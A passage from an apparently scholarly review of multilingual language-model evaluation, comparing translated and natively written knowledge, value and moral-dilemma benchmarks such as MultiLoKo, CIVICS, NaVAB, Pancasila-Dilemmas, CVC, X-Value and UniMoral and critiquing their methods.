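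Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and members of the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. They compared the ranking on all the annotated questions with the rankings on only the sensitive and only the agnostic questions. On average, 5.7 models changed rank on the sensitive questions and 3.4 on the agnostic ones. This difference is hard to interpret because agnostic questions make up 72 percent of the full set, so a ranking based on them will resemble the full ranking anyway. The sensitive set also has only 792 questions, which makes scores on it noisier.

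In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann and colleagues made a fairer comparison by drawing equal numbers of culturally sensitive and agnostic questions from MMLU. The two rankings of their 29 models correlated at 0.91 to 0.94 in every language. The models' wide range of ability may partly explain this agreement, but the result still suggests that cultural content within MMLU has little effect on how the models rank.

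For the native tests, three professional annotators labelled each of 100 questions per language. All three agreed on 65 percent of the Norwegian questions and 91 percent of the Estonian ones. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.25 in Danish to 0.83 in Estonian. The Danish kappa understates how often the annotators agreed, because 277 of the 300 Danish judgments were "culturally sensitive" and kappa discounts the agreement that such lopsided labels would produce by chance. All three agreed on 84 percent of the Danish questions, and Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by lopsided labels, was 0.88.

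GPT-5.2 labelled the remaining questions. It matched the human majority on 90.6 percent of the 500 native questions, and most of its mistakes were agnostic questions that it labelled sensitive. On held-out English questions from Global-MMLU, it matched only 73.3 percent and missed more than a third of the sensitive ones. Cues such as dollars and miles are easy to overlook in an English question. The main regressions don't use these labels, so errors in them don't affect the seven results.

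By these labels, 14 percent of Skolprov and 98 percent of SwedishFacts are culturally sensitive, which fits the content explanation. The tests in between fit it less well. NRK-Quiz is 86 percent sensitive and has a robust result, while the Estonian INCLUDE set is 17 percent sensitive and has a marginal one. One reason may be that the label doesn't record which culture a question is about. A question about the US Constitution and one about the Danish parliament both count as sensitive, but knowing the answer to one helps little with the other.

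### User preferences as a yardstick

A native test isn't automatically the better measure, so Wu and colleagues compared translated and native tests with an outside standard. They used Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They correlated the Arena's 30 December 2024 ranking of 30 popular models with rankings from benchmarks in five languages.

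The survey covers more than 2,000 benchmark papers, but its comparison of translated and native tests rests on a single native test in one language, the Chinese test CMMLU. Its correlation with the Arena ranking was 0.68, higher than that of either of two Chinese translations of MMLU. With 30 models, chance could move any of these correlations by around 0.2. The survey also doesn't account for the models' general ability.

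Other translated tests in Chinese did better than CMMLU: science questions from ARC reached 0.82 and maths problems reached 0.86. This suggests that the skill a benchmark measures can matter more than whether it is translated. The choice of translator mattered little for MMLU in Chinese, with 0.47 for the machine translation and 0.49 for the human one.

Results from Basque give some support for native tests. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), models' average scores on Basque benchmarks correlated above 0.80 with results from an arena in which people judged the models' Basque. The correlation was especially strong for the natively written tests. One of these, BertaQA, includes questions about local culture. The English version of those questions gave similar correlations to the Basque version, so the subject matter may have mattered more than the wording.

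But natively written benchmarks may not match what users prefer. According to *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, rankings on both INCLUDE and a translated set of competition maths problems had slight to moderate negative correlations with rankings on LMArena, the renamed Chatbot Arena. The paper attributes this to benchmarks that measure reasoning or recall more than use of the language. But when Wu and colleagues sorted user requests from Chatbot Arena and a similar collection, writing tasks made up 30 to 45 percent of them in every language they examined.

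### Local and translated questions in 31 languages

The Nordic and Baltic results give little evidence on whether a model's score in one language would be the same on a local test. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) examined this more directly. Native speakers of 31 languages wrote 500 questions per language about locally relevant topics, using Wikipedia pages popular in their language. Translators also put the English questions into the other 30 languages. Each model had two scores per language, one on local questions and one on translated English questions.

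The 11 models included Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and versions of Llama 3.1, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5. A model's scores on translated MMLU and native exams in the same language differed by as much as 22 percentage points. The languages that looked hardest also differed between the two tests, but the models ranked in the same order on both.

This conflicts less with the SwedishFacts result than it seems to. Hupkes and Bogoychev ranked models by their average over all the languages, so a strength in Thai could offset an unusual weakness in Swedish. Average scores also ranged from 34.4 percent for Gemini down to 2.5 percent for one Qwen model, and gaps that wide are hard to reverse. Some of the low scores had little to do with knowledge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 4.8 percent on the English questions because the researchers couldn't get it to answer in a form their scoring program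 could read.

Replacing the human translations with Google Translate lowered every model's average score by 2 to 34 percent of its value, but the model rankings from the two versions correlated at 0.97. *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, an earlier study from April 2024, tuned eight small models from the Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen 1.5 families and found nearly identical scores on human-translated and machine-translated MMLU.

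That study also tried to separate the effects of missing local knowledge from those of bad translation. It trained some models on Chinese instructions translated into English and back, and others on instructions translated from English. The round-trip data kept its Chinese subject matter despite being translated twice, and models trained on it did better on CMMLU in every case. Results on a Russian test were mixed. The models are now very old, but the Chinese result is consistent with the later work on content.

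A newer approach compares languages within the same questions. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tested about 80 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 13 languages. They estimated each model's ability from its answers, allowing for the difficulty of the questions, and then calculated:

knowledge gap = (local − English, on local questions) − (local − English, on culturally agnostic questions)

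The second bracket measures how much better the model works in English generally. Subtracting it should leave any advantage the local language gives for local knowledge. On agnostic questions, every model did better in English than in any of the local languages. After the subtraction, the local language had the advantage in 98 percent of the model-language combinations.

Translation could produce part of this result. The local questions were written in the local language and translated into English, while the agnostic questions were written in English and translated into the local language. If translation makes a question slightly harder, it lowers English scores on the local questions and local-language scores on the agnostic ones, and both widen the knowledge gap. Zhang and colleagues kept only translations of local questions that native speakers had rated highly, which should reduce the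 problem. But their method assumes that a question is equally difficult in every language, and even a highly rated translation may differ in difficulty from the original. The gap was larger for models from the region in question, which translation alone would not obviously explain.

### What carries over to value tests

Incremental validity can also be tested for values, but with different controls. Model size and reading ability explain much of why models do well on exams. On a questionnaire about tradition, scores on the translated and native versions could correlate because some models agree with nearly every statement, or because models from one company had similar training. A comparable study would have to measure each model's tendency to agree, for instance with pairs of opposite statements on unrelated topics. Researchers could then test whether the translated tradition score still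 predicts the native one after controlling for that tendency.

A good result would support comparisons between models, but not comparisons between languages, such as a finding that a model is less traditional in Swedish than in English. Neither tau nor R² detects a uniform gap. If every model scored lower on the native scale by the same amount, the constant a would absorb the difference. In MultiLoKo, the ranking of models stayed the same despite gaps of up to 22 points in individual languages.

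User preferences don't show whether a model's tradition score is right either. If people prefer its replies, that may be a sign that it knows the language well.

Researchers also could not easily set aside the culturally sensitive questions. Every question that Singh and colleagues sampled from Moral Scenarios, an MMLU subject in which the model judges whether described acts are wrong, counted as culturally sensitive. The questions have correct answers because the instructions ask about moral standards in the US. The annotators also disagreed most about this subject's labels. Removing every question that depends on culture might leave very little of a value test.

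The content explanation probably also applies to value benchmarks, but it is harder to check there because two scales labelled "tradition" may share little except the name, whereas medical questions in Skolprov and MMLU draw on much the same medicine.

Finally, the method needs many models. Thellmann and colleagues used 29, and two of their results still depended on whether the Qwen family was included. The study of yes and no answers to moral stories tested eight models, and the one on restrictions of human rights tested eleven. With so few models, an equation with three predictors could fit the scores closely by chance.

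## Value datasets built from local sources

Researchers can take native knowledge questions from school exams or citizenship tests. No comparable exams measure people's values, so a native value benchmark has to start from other texts, such as official documents, newspapers or online forums. Five datasets from 2024 to 2026 use such texts, mostly because their makers wanted to avoid the Western slant of existing tests. It is less clear how native these datasets are, because language models wrote or selected many of the items, and several of the category schemes come from governments or Western psychology.

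### Statements chosen by hand

The slowest method is to have people read documents and pick out statements. Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues (2024) did this for *CIVICS*, collecting 699 statements in German, Italian, French, Turkish and English. The statements cover nine national contexts, because the French ones come from France and Canada, and the English ones from Australia, Canada, Singapore and the UK. Team members with native or near-native command of each language chose the statements from material by governments, political parties, news agencies and campaign groups. The topics were immigration, disability rights, LGBTQI rights, social welfare and surrogacy. The team avoided machine translation because of its errors, and because they wanted to record values as people in each country phrase them.

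Most of the values in CIVICS are rights. Five of the researchers labelled the statements with terms such as "anti-discrimination" and "right to housing", which they defined from documents like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Three people labelled each statement, and after discussion they chose identical labels for 638 of the 699. But the five labellers were all White, between 25 and 45, and based in the US, the UK or the EU. A religious conservative in Turkey might have labelled the Turkish statements with duties rather than rights.

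The scoring guards against models that answer "yes" to everything. Pistilli and colleagues tested seven base models (models without chat training): Llama 3 (8B and 70B), Qwen1.5 72B, Yi (6B and 34B), DeepSeek 67B and Aquila2 34B. They gave each model six questions about each statement, three of the form "Is the following statement true?" and three of the form "Is the following statement false?" A model counted as agreeing only if it leaned towards "yes" on the first kind and "no" on the second. The most common result was "neutral", which suggests that the models often gave the same answer to a question and its opposite.

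Five chat models (Qwen1.5-32B, Command-R, Mistral-7B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Llama 3 8B) then answered in full sentences. Command-R also rated every answer from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), or marked it as a refusal. The models saw the same German, Italian, French and Turkish statements in the original language and in English translation. On the German statements, they refused 77 times in English and 29 times in German, out of 915 answers in each language. On the Italian statements, they refused 52 times in English and 23 times in Italian.

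This might mean that developers train models to refuse mainly in English. Lost context could also explain it, since a complaint about "our laws" is obviously about Italy when written in Italian, but not once it is translated. Or Command-R may have missed some refusals in other languages. Qwen alone produced 257 of the 351 refusals, so the finding largely describes one model.

A larger problem is that asking whether a statement is true can turn a question of value into one of fact. One British statement is that a surrogate is the child's legal parent at birth. Command-R called it true and Mistral replied that it depends on the jurisdiction, but neither answer reveals a view about surrogacy.

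Comparing countries within CIVICS is also risky. Some of the German statements on immigration come from the far-right party AfD, and some of the Italian ones on LGBTQI rights come from Arcigay, a group that campaigns for them. All 32 French-Canadian statements are about LGBTQI rights. If a model agrees more in one country's language than in another's, the choice of sources could fully explain the difference. Pistilli and colleagues say the dataset isn't meant to cover the full range of values that speakers of a language hold.

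### Values extracted from the news

Ju, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe the NaVAB benchmark in *Benchmarking Multi-National Value Alignment for Large Language Models*. They started with about 6.1 million news items, too many to read by hand, from China, the US, the UK, France and Germany. They argue that questionnaires are short and miss topics that matter locally, whereas news covers what governments and the public are discussing. They assume that outlets check their content against the country's values before publishing it.

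That assumption fits some of the sources much better than others. The Chinese material comes from the foreign ministry, the Hong Kong government, the *People's Daily* and Xuexi Qiangguo, a Communist Party study platform. The American material comes from CNN and *The New York Times*, private companies that often criticise the government. An earlier version of the paper, by Shi, Ju and colleagues (2025), lists the collections used. The *New York Times* articles date from 2000 to 2007. The German collection is called German-PD-Newspapers. "PD" probably stands for public domain, which would mean the newspapers are old enough for their copyright to have expired. A model whose answers differ from the views in those newspapers could still match the views of most Germans today.

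A program grouped the articles by topic. GPT-4 then picked out the topics that involve values and extracted statements from them, such as ethical claims and policy positions. It also wrote a question and an opposite statement for each one. People checked the output at several stages. The result is about 68,500 statements, 77 percent of them from China. Roughly half are "official", meaning the outlet itself expresses the view, and the rest are quotations from people or organisations.

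Between extracting statements and writing questions, Shi and colleagues applied a step called Conflict Reduction. They linked related articles in a network, identified each source's dominant position, and removed statements that departed strongly from it, because they thought a nation's values should be coherent. But people within one country disagree about issues such as abortion, and removing the minority view leaves the majority view of a few newsrooms. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that media sources may miss a nation's core values and the diversity of its people's views.

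They also report that Conflict Reduction raised the multiple-choice scores of Llama 3.1 8B by about 1 to 3 percentage points, which they take as a sign that it works. But scores would probably rise even if it didn't, because a model with consistent views can't agree with both of two contradictory statements, and removing one of them raises its score.

Ju and colleagues scored models in two ways. In the multiple-choice version, a model's answer counts as correct if the model assigns a higher probability to the original statement than to the opposite statement written by GPT-4. In the other version, the model writes its own answer, and GPT-4 classifies that answer as closer to one of the two statements. The tests covered Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), Qwen2.5 (7B and 72B), Mixtral, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5.

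On multiple choice, the five strongest models scored between 90 and 93 percent for China, the US, the UK and France, and between 81 and 87 percent for Germany. It would be odd for one model to share the values of both the *People's Daily* and *The New York Times* nine times out of ten, so perhaps most of the statements are uncontroversial. Models may also assign a higher probability to a sentence based on real news than to an artificial reversal of it, regardless of their content. When the same models wrote their own answers, they scored between 38 and 55 percent.

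Shi and colleagues consider both methods reliable because the results vary little between countries, but scores would also vary little if neither method measured national values. In addition, all 20 of Mixtral's figures in the published paper are identical to those that the earlier version gave for a different model, Qwen2.5-14B, so at least one of the two tables must be wrong.

### Dilemmas based on Indonesia's state principles

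NaVAB takes a country's values from what its media publish, without surveying residents. *Pancasila-Dilemmas* (Supryadi, Irfan and colleagues, July 2026) also starts from news, but had Indonesians answer its questions. Pancasila is Indonesia's founding state ideology. Its five principles are belief in one God, just and civilised humanity, national unity, democracy, and social justice. The researchers chose it because it guides everyday conduct in Indonesia as well as law and politics.

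The dataset began with 279,362 headlines that the news site Kompas published in 2024. Removing near-duplicates left 9,155, and GPT-4o classified 2,075 of these as involving a dilemma. From each of those articles, the model wrote a short scenario, a question and four possible actions, and assigned one of the five principles. Two Indonesian doctoral students reviewed the results and rejected 241, which left 1,834 questions. Only 92 of them concern religion, compared with 552 on democracy.

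The dilemmas come from Indonesian events, but GPT-4o wrote the four actions to choose from. To make the actions differ, the researchers checked them against the Thomas-Kilmann instrument, an imported 1977 scheme from management research that sorts responses to conflict into five styles, such as competing and compromising.

The answers are the most clearly Indonesian part of the dataset. They come from 185 people of varied religions, ethnicities and occupations, five of whom answered each question. A model's score on a question is the share of those five people who chose the same option as the model, so it scores 0.6 if it agrees with three of them. The Probabilistic Match Score is the average over all questions. A second measure is how often the model picks the most popular option.

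Supryadi and colleagues tested 50 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi-K2.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and several trained for Southeast Asia. GPT-5.4 did best, with a match score of 0.515, and chose the most popular option on 73.2 percent of the questions. The researchers interpret scores of this size as substantial misalignment with Indonesian preferences.

This conclusion seems too strong. The respondents often disagreed, so even a model that always chose the most popular option would average only 0.616, compared with 0.25 for random guessing. Fleiss' kappa among the respondents was between 0.17 and 0.19, depending on the principle. If the four options were about equally popular overall, this implies that two respondents picked the same action about 40 percent of the time. On that estimate, GPT-5.4 agrees with the average respondent more often than the respondents agree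 with each other.

Low agreement also complicates the finding that models do worst on unity and religion, which the researchers attribute to a lack of local knowledge. Respondents agreed least about unity, which lowers the highest score a model could reach on it. With five respondents, an option can be the "most popular" with only two votes if the other three people each choose something different. The religion score is also based on just 92 questions.

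Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro to answer as an Indonesian citizen guided by Pancasila raised its match score from 0.425 to 0.504, but the same instruction slightly lowered GPT-5.4's. Regional training helped only a little. Sahabat-AI, an Indonesian model built on Gemma 2 9B, scored 0.490 without the Pancasila instruction, compared with 0.484 for Gemma itself.

In another test, models wrote their own solutions, and GPT-4o-mini sorted these into the five conflict styles. For most models, the cooperative "collaborating" style was by far the most common. The human answers were spread more evenly, but people had chosen from four prepared options that usually represented four different styles. They might also have given more cooperative answers if they had written their own.

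### Rules filtered through Chinese state values

The Chinese state also promotes an official list of 12 "core socialist values", including patriotism, harmony, equality and the rule of law. In *CVC*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) based a corpus of 257,609 rules on these values. Each rule is a short judgment about an action, for example that one should help others. They divided the 12 values into 50 narrower ones using a literature review and a panel of experts.

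They argue in part that American rule collections conflict with Chinese norms on subjects such as firearms and suicide. They also criticise earlier Chinese benchmarks, including CMoralEval, for relying on Confucian ideas and covering at most 40 percent of the 50 narrower values. That percentage is somewhat circular, because the critics drew up the list of values themselves.

Of the 262,089 rules in the corpus's first version, 71,411 came from two of the American collections, Social Chemistry 101 and the Moral Integrity Corpus. A Chinese model, Qwen2.5-72B, had removed rules that didn't fit the state framework, keeping 11 percent of the first and 34 percent of the second. It also extracted the other 190,678 rules from Chinese material, including the forums Zhihu and Tieba, the *People's Daily* and earlier datasets.

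Forum posts could show what ordinary people think, but the filter also applied to the rules from Chinese sources and would probably have removed any popular opinion that conflicted with the state's list. Wu and colleagues describe the corpus as human-annotated, but people checked only 36,000 of the rules, and language models reviewed the rest.

To test the corpus, the researchers had Qwen write 170 scenarios about surrogacy, drugs, prejudice, firearms, politics and suicide. Each scenario offered one action based on a CVC rule, one based on an American rule and one distractor. Five Chinese evaluators who had not worked on the corpus chose the CVC action between 87.5 and 98.2 percent of the time. Seven models did so at least 70.5 percent of the time on average: DeepSeek-V3, Doubao 1.5, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o.

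These figures show that five Chinese readers found the CVC actions acceptable. They are weaker evidence that the corpus is better than the American collections in general, because the researchers took the six topics from examples they had already identified as conflicting with Chinese values.

On politics, Doubao chose the CVC action 86 percent of the time, while no Western model exceeded 47 percent. Wu and colleagues suggest that this reflects different political values. But Qwen, the Chinese model that wrote the scenarios, chose it 39 percent of the time, less often than Llama or GPT-4o. The human evaluators also varied on this topic, from 68 to 96 percent.

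Wu and colleagues paired rules that conflict in practice and used Qwen to turn the pairs into 404,505 dilemmas. When they gave 10,998 of these to 17 models, the models disagreed on 7,191. Chinese models usually agreed with one another on more than 80 percent of the choices, but they agreed with some Western models, such as Claude 3 Sonnet, on only 69 to 76 percent. Either shared culture or similar training data might explain the difference.

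### Judging whether an answer is acceptable

Unlike the other four datasets, X-Value tests whether a model can tell if the values in someone else's answer to a question are appropriate (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Cross-lingual Values Assessment*). A model could recognise that an answer is unacceptable and still give the same answer when a user asks it the question. The researchers had content moderation in mind, where a text can promote prejudice without breaking an explicit rule.

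The dataset's first version had more than 5,000 question-answer pairs in 18 languages, and the current one has 4,750 in 14 languages. The questions come from online platforms such as Reddit. Language models wrote many of the answers, and for the riskier ones the researchers used models without the usual safety restrictions. They sorted the issues into seven categories based on Schwartz's theory, because earlier research had found that its structure was stable across cultures.

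Two native speakers judged each answer and a third settled disagreements, but they all followed the same international rules. These required answers to respect the consensus on issues where the world broadly agrees, such as terrorism, and to stay neutral and include several views where countries or cultures differ, as on many religious questions. The annotators therefore applied a global standard in their own language rather than reporting what people around them believe.

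The quality check further limited the annotators' independence. For each language, the researchers included answers that several language models had unanimously called inappropriate, and they considered the annotation satisfactory if a native speaker agreed on more than 95 percent of them. This check could not distinguish a careless annotator from one who saw a local reason to accept such answers.

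Chen and colleagues tested ten models: GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.6, Seed-2.0-Pro, Qwen-3.5-Plus, and two versions each of Claude Opus (4.5 and 4.6), GPT (5.2 and 5.4) and Gemini (3 Flash and 3.1 Pro). The models matched the annotators on 69 to 76 percent of the answers with only a definition of appropriate values, and on 74 to 83 percent with a checklist based on the annotation rules. The reported figures imply that about 65 percent of the answers are inappropriate, so a model that labeled every answer inappropriate would match the annotators about 65 percent of the time.

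Differences between languages were large but unstable. With the definition alone, GPT-5.2 scored highest in Spanish (83.1 percent) and lowest in Chinese (56.7 percent). With the checklist, it scored highest in Chinese (79.1 percent), and its Spanish score fell to 68.3 percent. The checklist made the model much stricter. It caught 95 percent of the inappropriate answers, up from 58 percent, but accepted only 37 percent of the appropriate ones, down from 92 percent. Each language also has its own questions and annotators, so neither set of scores shows in which language the model judges values best.

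### What makes a value dataset native

The word "native" can refer to the original text, the wording of the items, the categories, or the people whose judgment sets the standard.

| Dataset | Original text | Who worded the items | Categories | Standard for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIVICS | Official, party and campaign documents | The institutions; native speakers selected | International rights documents | None; agreement is recorded |
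| NaVAB | National news | GPT-4, from articles | Topics that GPT-4 selected | Dominant view in the media |
| Pancasila-Dilemmas | Indonesian news | GPT-4o, with native review | State ideology | Five Indonesians per question |
| CVC | Chinese websites and press; American rules | Mostly Qwen2.5-72B | State values | The action based on a CVC rule |
| X-Value | Online platforms | Platform users and language models | Schwartz's theory | Native speakers with shared rules |

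None of the five datasets is local in every respect. CIVICS arguably has the most local wording, since its statements existed before the research began. The scoring standard is arguably most local in Pancasila-Dilemmas, where a model's score depends on what Indonesians chose. For judging whether a model suits Indonesian users, this standard probably matters more than who wrote the questions.

Model-written items are still a weakness. Native reviewers can fix awkward Indonesian and reject implausible choices, but they can't add the dilemmas and actions that GPT-4o failed to generate. GPT-4o was also tested on the Pancasila items, and choosing among options written in its own style could have affected its score.

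There is a reasonable case for using state categories. Schools and media in China teach the core socialist values, so the list shapes how people there talk about right and wrong, and a Western scheme would miss some of that. It becomes a problem when a dataset also uses the state's list to filter opinions, as CVC did. Pancasila-Dilemmas used the state ideology only to label the questions, and respondents could choose any of the four actions.

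### Two Indonesian scores for one model

GPT-5.4 chose the most popular option on 73.2 percent of the Pancasila dilemmas and scored 73.7 percent on the Indonesian part of X-Value using only the definition. The two figures do not necessarily confirm each other, even though both tests concern values and are in Indonesian.

Suppose both datasets included a question about whether a state school should require religious dress. In Pancasila-Dilemmas, GPT-5.4 would have to pick one course of action, and it would score a point if that was the most common choice among five Indonesians. In X-Value, it would read someone else's answer and judge whether it was acceptable. X-Value's annotators would expect a neutral answer because cultures differ on the issue. A reply that firmly backed the Indonesian majority could therefore score a point in Pancasila-Dilemmas but be labelled inappropriate in X-Value.

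The similarity between 73.2 and 73.7 is therefore a coincidence, and a 30-point gap would have been just as hard to interpret. One score could be converted into the other only if both tests measured the same construct and had something linking them, such as shared items.

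## Moral dilemmas translated from English and collected natively

Shared items are easier to find in research on moral judgment, where several studies have given models the same dilemmas in more than one language. Some have also collected judgments from speakers of each language, so this research offers the closest existing comparison of translated and native tests on moral content.

An English dilemma and a natively written Hindi one differ in wording, in cultural content (the laws, holidays and family customs they describe) and in whose judgment counts as the correct answer. Any of these differences could cause a gap between the two scores, so interpreting the gap requires knowing which of them a study varies.

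### An early experiment in Japanese

*Does Cross-Cultural Alignment Change the Commonsense Morality of Language Models?* (Jinnai, 2024) tried to separate language from origin using two datasets. JCommonsenseMorality contains short sentences from crowd workers in Japan, each labelled as morally wrong or not. "I'm addicted to gambling", for example, is labelled wrong. The other dataset is the commonsense part of ETHICS, an English benchmark from 2021 whose sentences and judgments came from people in the US, Canada and Britain.

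Jinnai machine-translated each dataset into the other language, which gave four training sets. He then trained three Japanese models (CALM2 7B, llm-jp 13B and Swallow 7B) on each set and tested them on new Japanese sentences. The table shows the percentage they judged correctly.

| Training data | CALM2 | llm-jp | Swallow |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Japan, in Japanese | 78.4 | 75.8 | 78.1 |
| From Japan, translated into English | 67.7 | 70.3 | 76.3 |
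| From English speakers, translated into Japanese | 49.1 | 63.2 | 75.5 |
| From English speakers, in English | 53.4 | 67.0 | 70.8 |

All three models learned more about Japanese judgments from Japanese data in English than from Western data in Japanese, although the difference was under one point for Swallow. Jinnai suggests that cultural differences may be harder for models to bridge than language differences.

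Results on the English test sentences support this less well. Swallow scored 78.8 percent on them after training on the Japanese data, but 66.1 percent after training on ETHICS itself. llm-jp never got above 41 percent, which is worse than guessing. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the sentences' content from the effect of the moral judgments, because the Japanese workers supplied both. A model might have learned what people in Japan disapprove of, or only which situations the Japanese sentences tend to describe.

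### The same pattern in translated and "native" sets

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) makes a much larger comparison, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. A 2026 revision covers 13 open-weight models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, OLMo 2 32B, Mistral 7B, four sizes of Qwen3.5 (2B to 27B) and four of Gemma 4 (E2B to 26B).

The translated part of the comparison used two English benchmarks and a Chinese one. ETHICS has more than 130,000 items on commonsense morality, duty, justice, well-being and virtue. MoralExceptQA has 148 scenarios in which someone breaks a rule, possibly with good reason. CMoralEval, written and judged in Chinese, supplied 6,072 items. SeamlessM4T-v2, a machine translation system, translated each benchmark into the other five languages. The correct answers stayed the same in every language, so a model answering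 ETHICS in Hindi scores well if it agrees with English speakers.

For the native part, Farid and colleagues used 194 dilemmas from UniMoral, which Kumar and Jurgens published in February 2025 in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*. Each dilemma offers two actions. Three people per language said which they would choose, and the majority choice counts as the correct answer for that language.

The models reasoned step by step in the language of the question and then gave a verdict. The measure is weighted F1, which combines how often a model is right when it gives an answer with how many of the cases calling for that answer it finds. It runs from 0 to 1. If the two possible answers are equally common, random guessing scores about 0.5 and giving the same answer every time scores about 0.33. These are the averages over the 13 models:

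| Test | English | Spanish | Russian | Chinese | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS, commonsense | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| ETHICS, duty | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| MoralExceptQA | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| CMoralEval | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| UniMoral | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

The pattern from the translated English sets recurs in UniMoral. English ranks first, Spanish second and Hindi last, and the ranking differs from MoralExceptQA's only in the order of Russian and Chinese. Farid and colleagues conclude that neither translation nor the origin of the correct answers can be the main explanation, because UniMoral's dilemmas and judgments are both native to each language.

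### Where UniMoral's dilemmas came from

Kumar and Jurgens describe their dataset differently, although both also co-wrote *One Model, Many Morals*. They started with 16 dilemmas from English-language psychology research, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. Llama 3.1 70B wrote new English scenarios based on these. A second batch came from Reddit posts, which Llama 3.3 70B rewrote as dilemmas. SeamlessM4T-v2 then translated everything into the other five languages, and people checked the translations.

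UniMoral's judgments are native, but its dilemmas were translated from English with the same system as the translated ETHICS. The manual check seems to have missed some errors. In an example that Kumar and Jurgens print, a police officer named Kevin has to arrest his cousin on weak evidence. One option in English is to delay the arrest and investigate further, at the risk that the real culprit will claim more victims. The Chinese version of this option gives only the risk, and it translates "claim" as "assert".

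The Chinese translation uses two incompatible words for the suspect, who is Kevin's cousin. The scenario uses *tangxiong*, the son of a father's brother, but the option to arrest him uses *biaoxiongdi*, which covers cousins on the mother's side or through a father's sister. This could affect responses because the dilemma is about family loyalty.

UniMoral therefore can't rule out translation as the cause of the English advantage. In UniMoral, ETHICS and MoralExceptQA, English is the only language in which the models read the original text. CMoralEval is the one set where English is a translation, and English still scored slightly higher there than Chinese. (The paper's text ranks Russian first on this set, but the scores for individual models put English marginally ahead.) But all six averages on CMoralEval are near or below chance, so they are weak evidence about any language.

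UniMoral does help with the other part of the argument. English still led when speakers of each language supplied their own correct answers, which suggests that its lead didn't come only from using English speakers' answers as the correct ones.

### Very low scores and differing judgments

Some of the Hindi and Arabic scores are too low to be explained by moral disagreement. On UniMoral, where people chose the two actions about equally often, eight of the 13 models scored below 0.33 in Hindi, so they would have done better by always picking the same option. Qwen3.5 27B scored 0.93 on the justice items in Hindi but 0.13 on the duty items, and if it understands Hindi well enough for the first set, it should not do so badly on the second.

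The answer format is a likely cause. The models had to return their verdict in a fixed machine-readable form, and Farid and colleagues print one example in which the Hindi reply contained no usable verdict. If the scoring treated such replies as wrong, part of the gap between languages reflects how well models follow formatting instructions in Hindi.

The gap also depends heavily on the model. On UniMoral, Llama 3.3 70B scored between 0.67 and 0.76 in all six languages, with Arabic highest. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.90 in Arabic and 0.79 in Hindi, compared with 0.77 in English. Kumar and Jurgens had found a similar pattern when models predicted individual people's choices from their descriptions of themselves. Llama 3.1 8B scored 66 out of 100 in English and 64 in Hindi, while Phi-3.5-mini scored 62 and 46. Averages over all models don't show these differences. On the commonsense part of ETHICS,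 however, Llama 3.1 8B did clearly better in English than in any other language.

Part of the gap on UniMoral may come from differences between the people whose choices serve as the correct answers in each language. Farid and colleagues counted how often a model answered the same dilemma differently in two languages. Among English, Spanish and Russian, answers differed on only 9 to 13 percent of UniMoral's items, yet the average F1 score fell 18 points, from 0.75 in English to 0.57 in Russian. If the correct answers were the same in both languages, a model that changed 13 percent of its answers could lose at most 13 points of accuracy. F1 is not quite accuracy, and the count may leave out unusable replies, but differing human choices probably explain some of the fall. With three people per dilemma, even two groups from the same city would produce different majorities on some items.

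Farid and colleagues also examined which moral concerns predict the models' verdicts. In the translated sets, words associated with care for others correlated with a verdict of "permissible" in four of the six languages. For UniMoral, they used the annotators' scores on a questionnaire about moral values, and care predicted the models' choices in no language. Farid and colleagues take this as a sign that models weigh values inconsistently. But the words are part of the text that the model reads, while the questionnaire scores describe three people whom the prompt doesn't mention, so there is little reason to expect a model's choice to follow those scores, whatever its own values.

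### Varying the story and the reasoning separately

Because Farid and colleagues had models reason in the language of the question, their results combine the effect of reading a dilemma in Hindi with the effect of reasoning in Hindi. The January 2026 study *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* separated these two effects for English and Chinese.

The English set had 847 stories from Reddit's r/AmItheAsshole forum, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. The Chinese set had 1,048 dilemmas from CMoralEval, rewritten as first-person stories. Language models translated each set into the other language.

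Every story appeared in English and Chinese, and the researchers told each model to reason about each version once in English and once in Chinese. Nine models completed all four combinations: Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B, Ernie 4.5 21B, GLM-4.6, Grok 4, Magistral Medium, Nemotron Nano 9B and GPT-OSS-20B. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini could not be fully tested because they did not reason in Chinese when told to.

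Let Y(s, r) be the percentage of stories in which a model blames the narrator, when the story is in language s and the reasoning in language r. The two effects are:

input effect = ½ · ( |Y(zh, en) − Y(en, en)| + |Y(zh, zh) − Y(en, zh)| )

reasoning effect = ½ · ( |Y(en, zh) − Y(en, en)| + |Y(zh, zh) − Y(zh, en)| )

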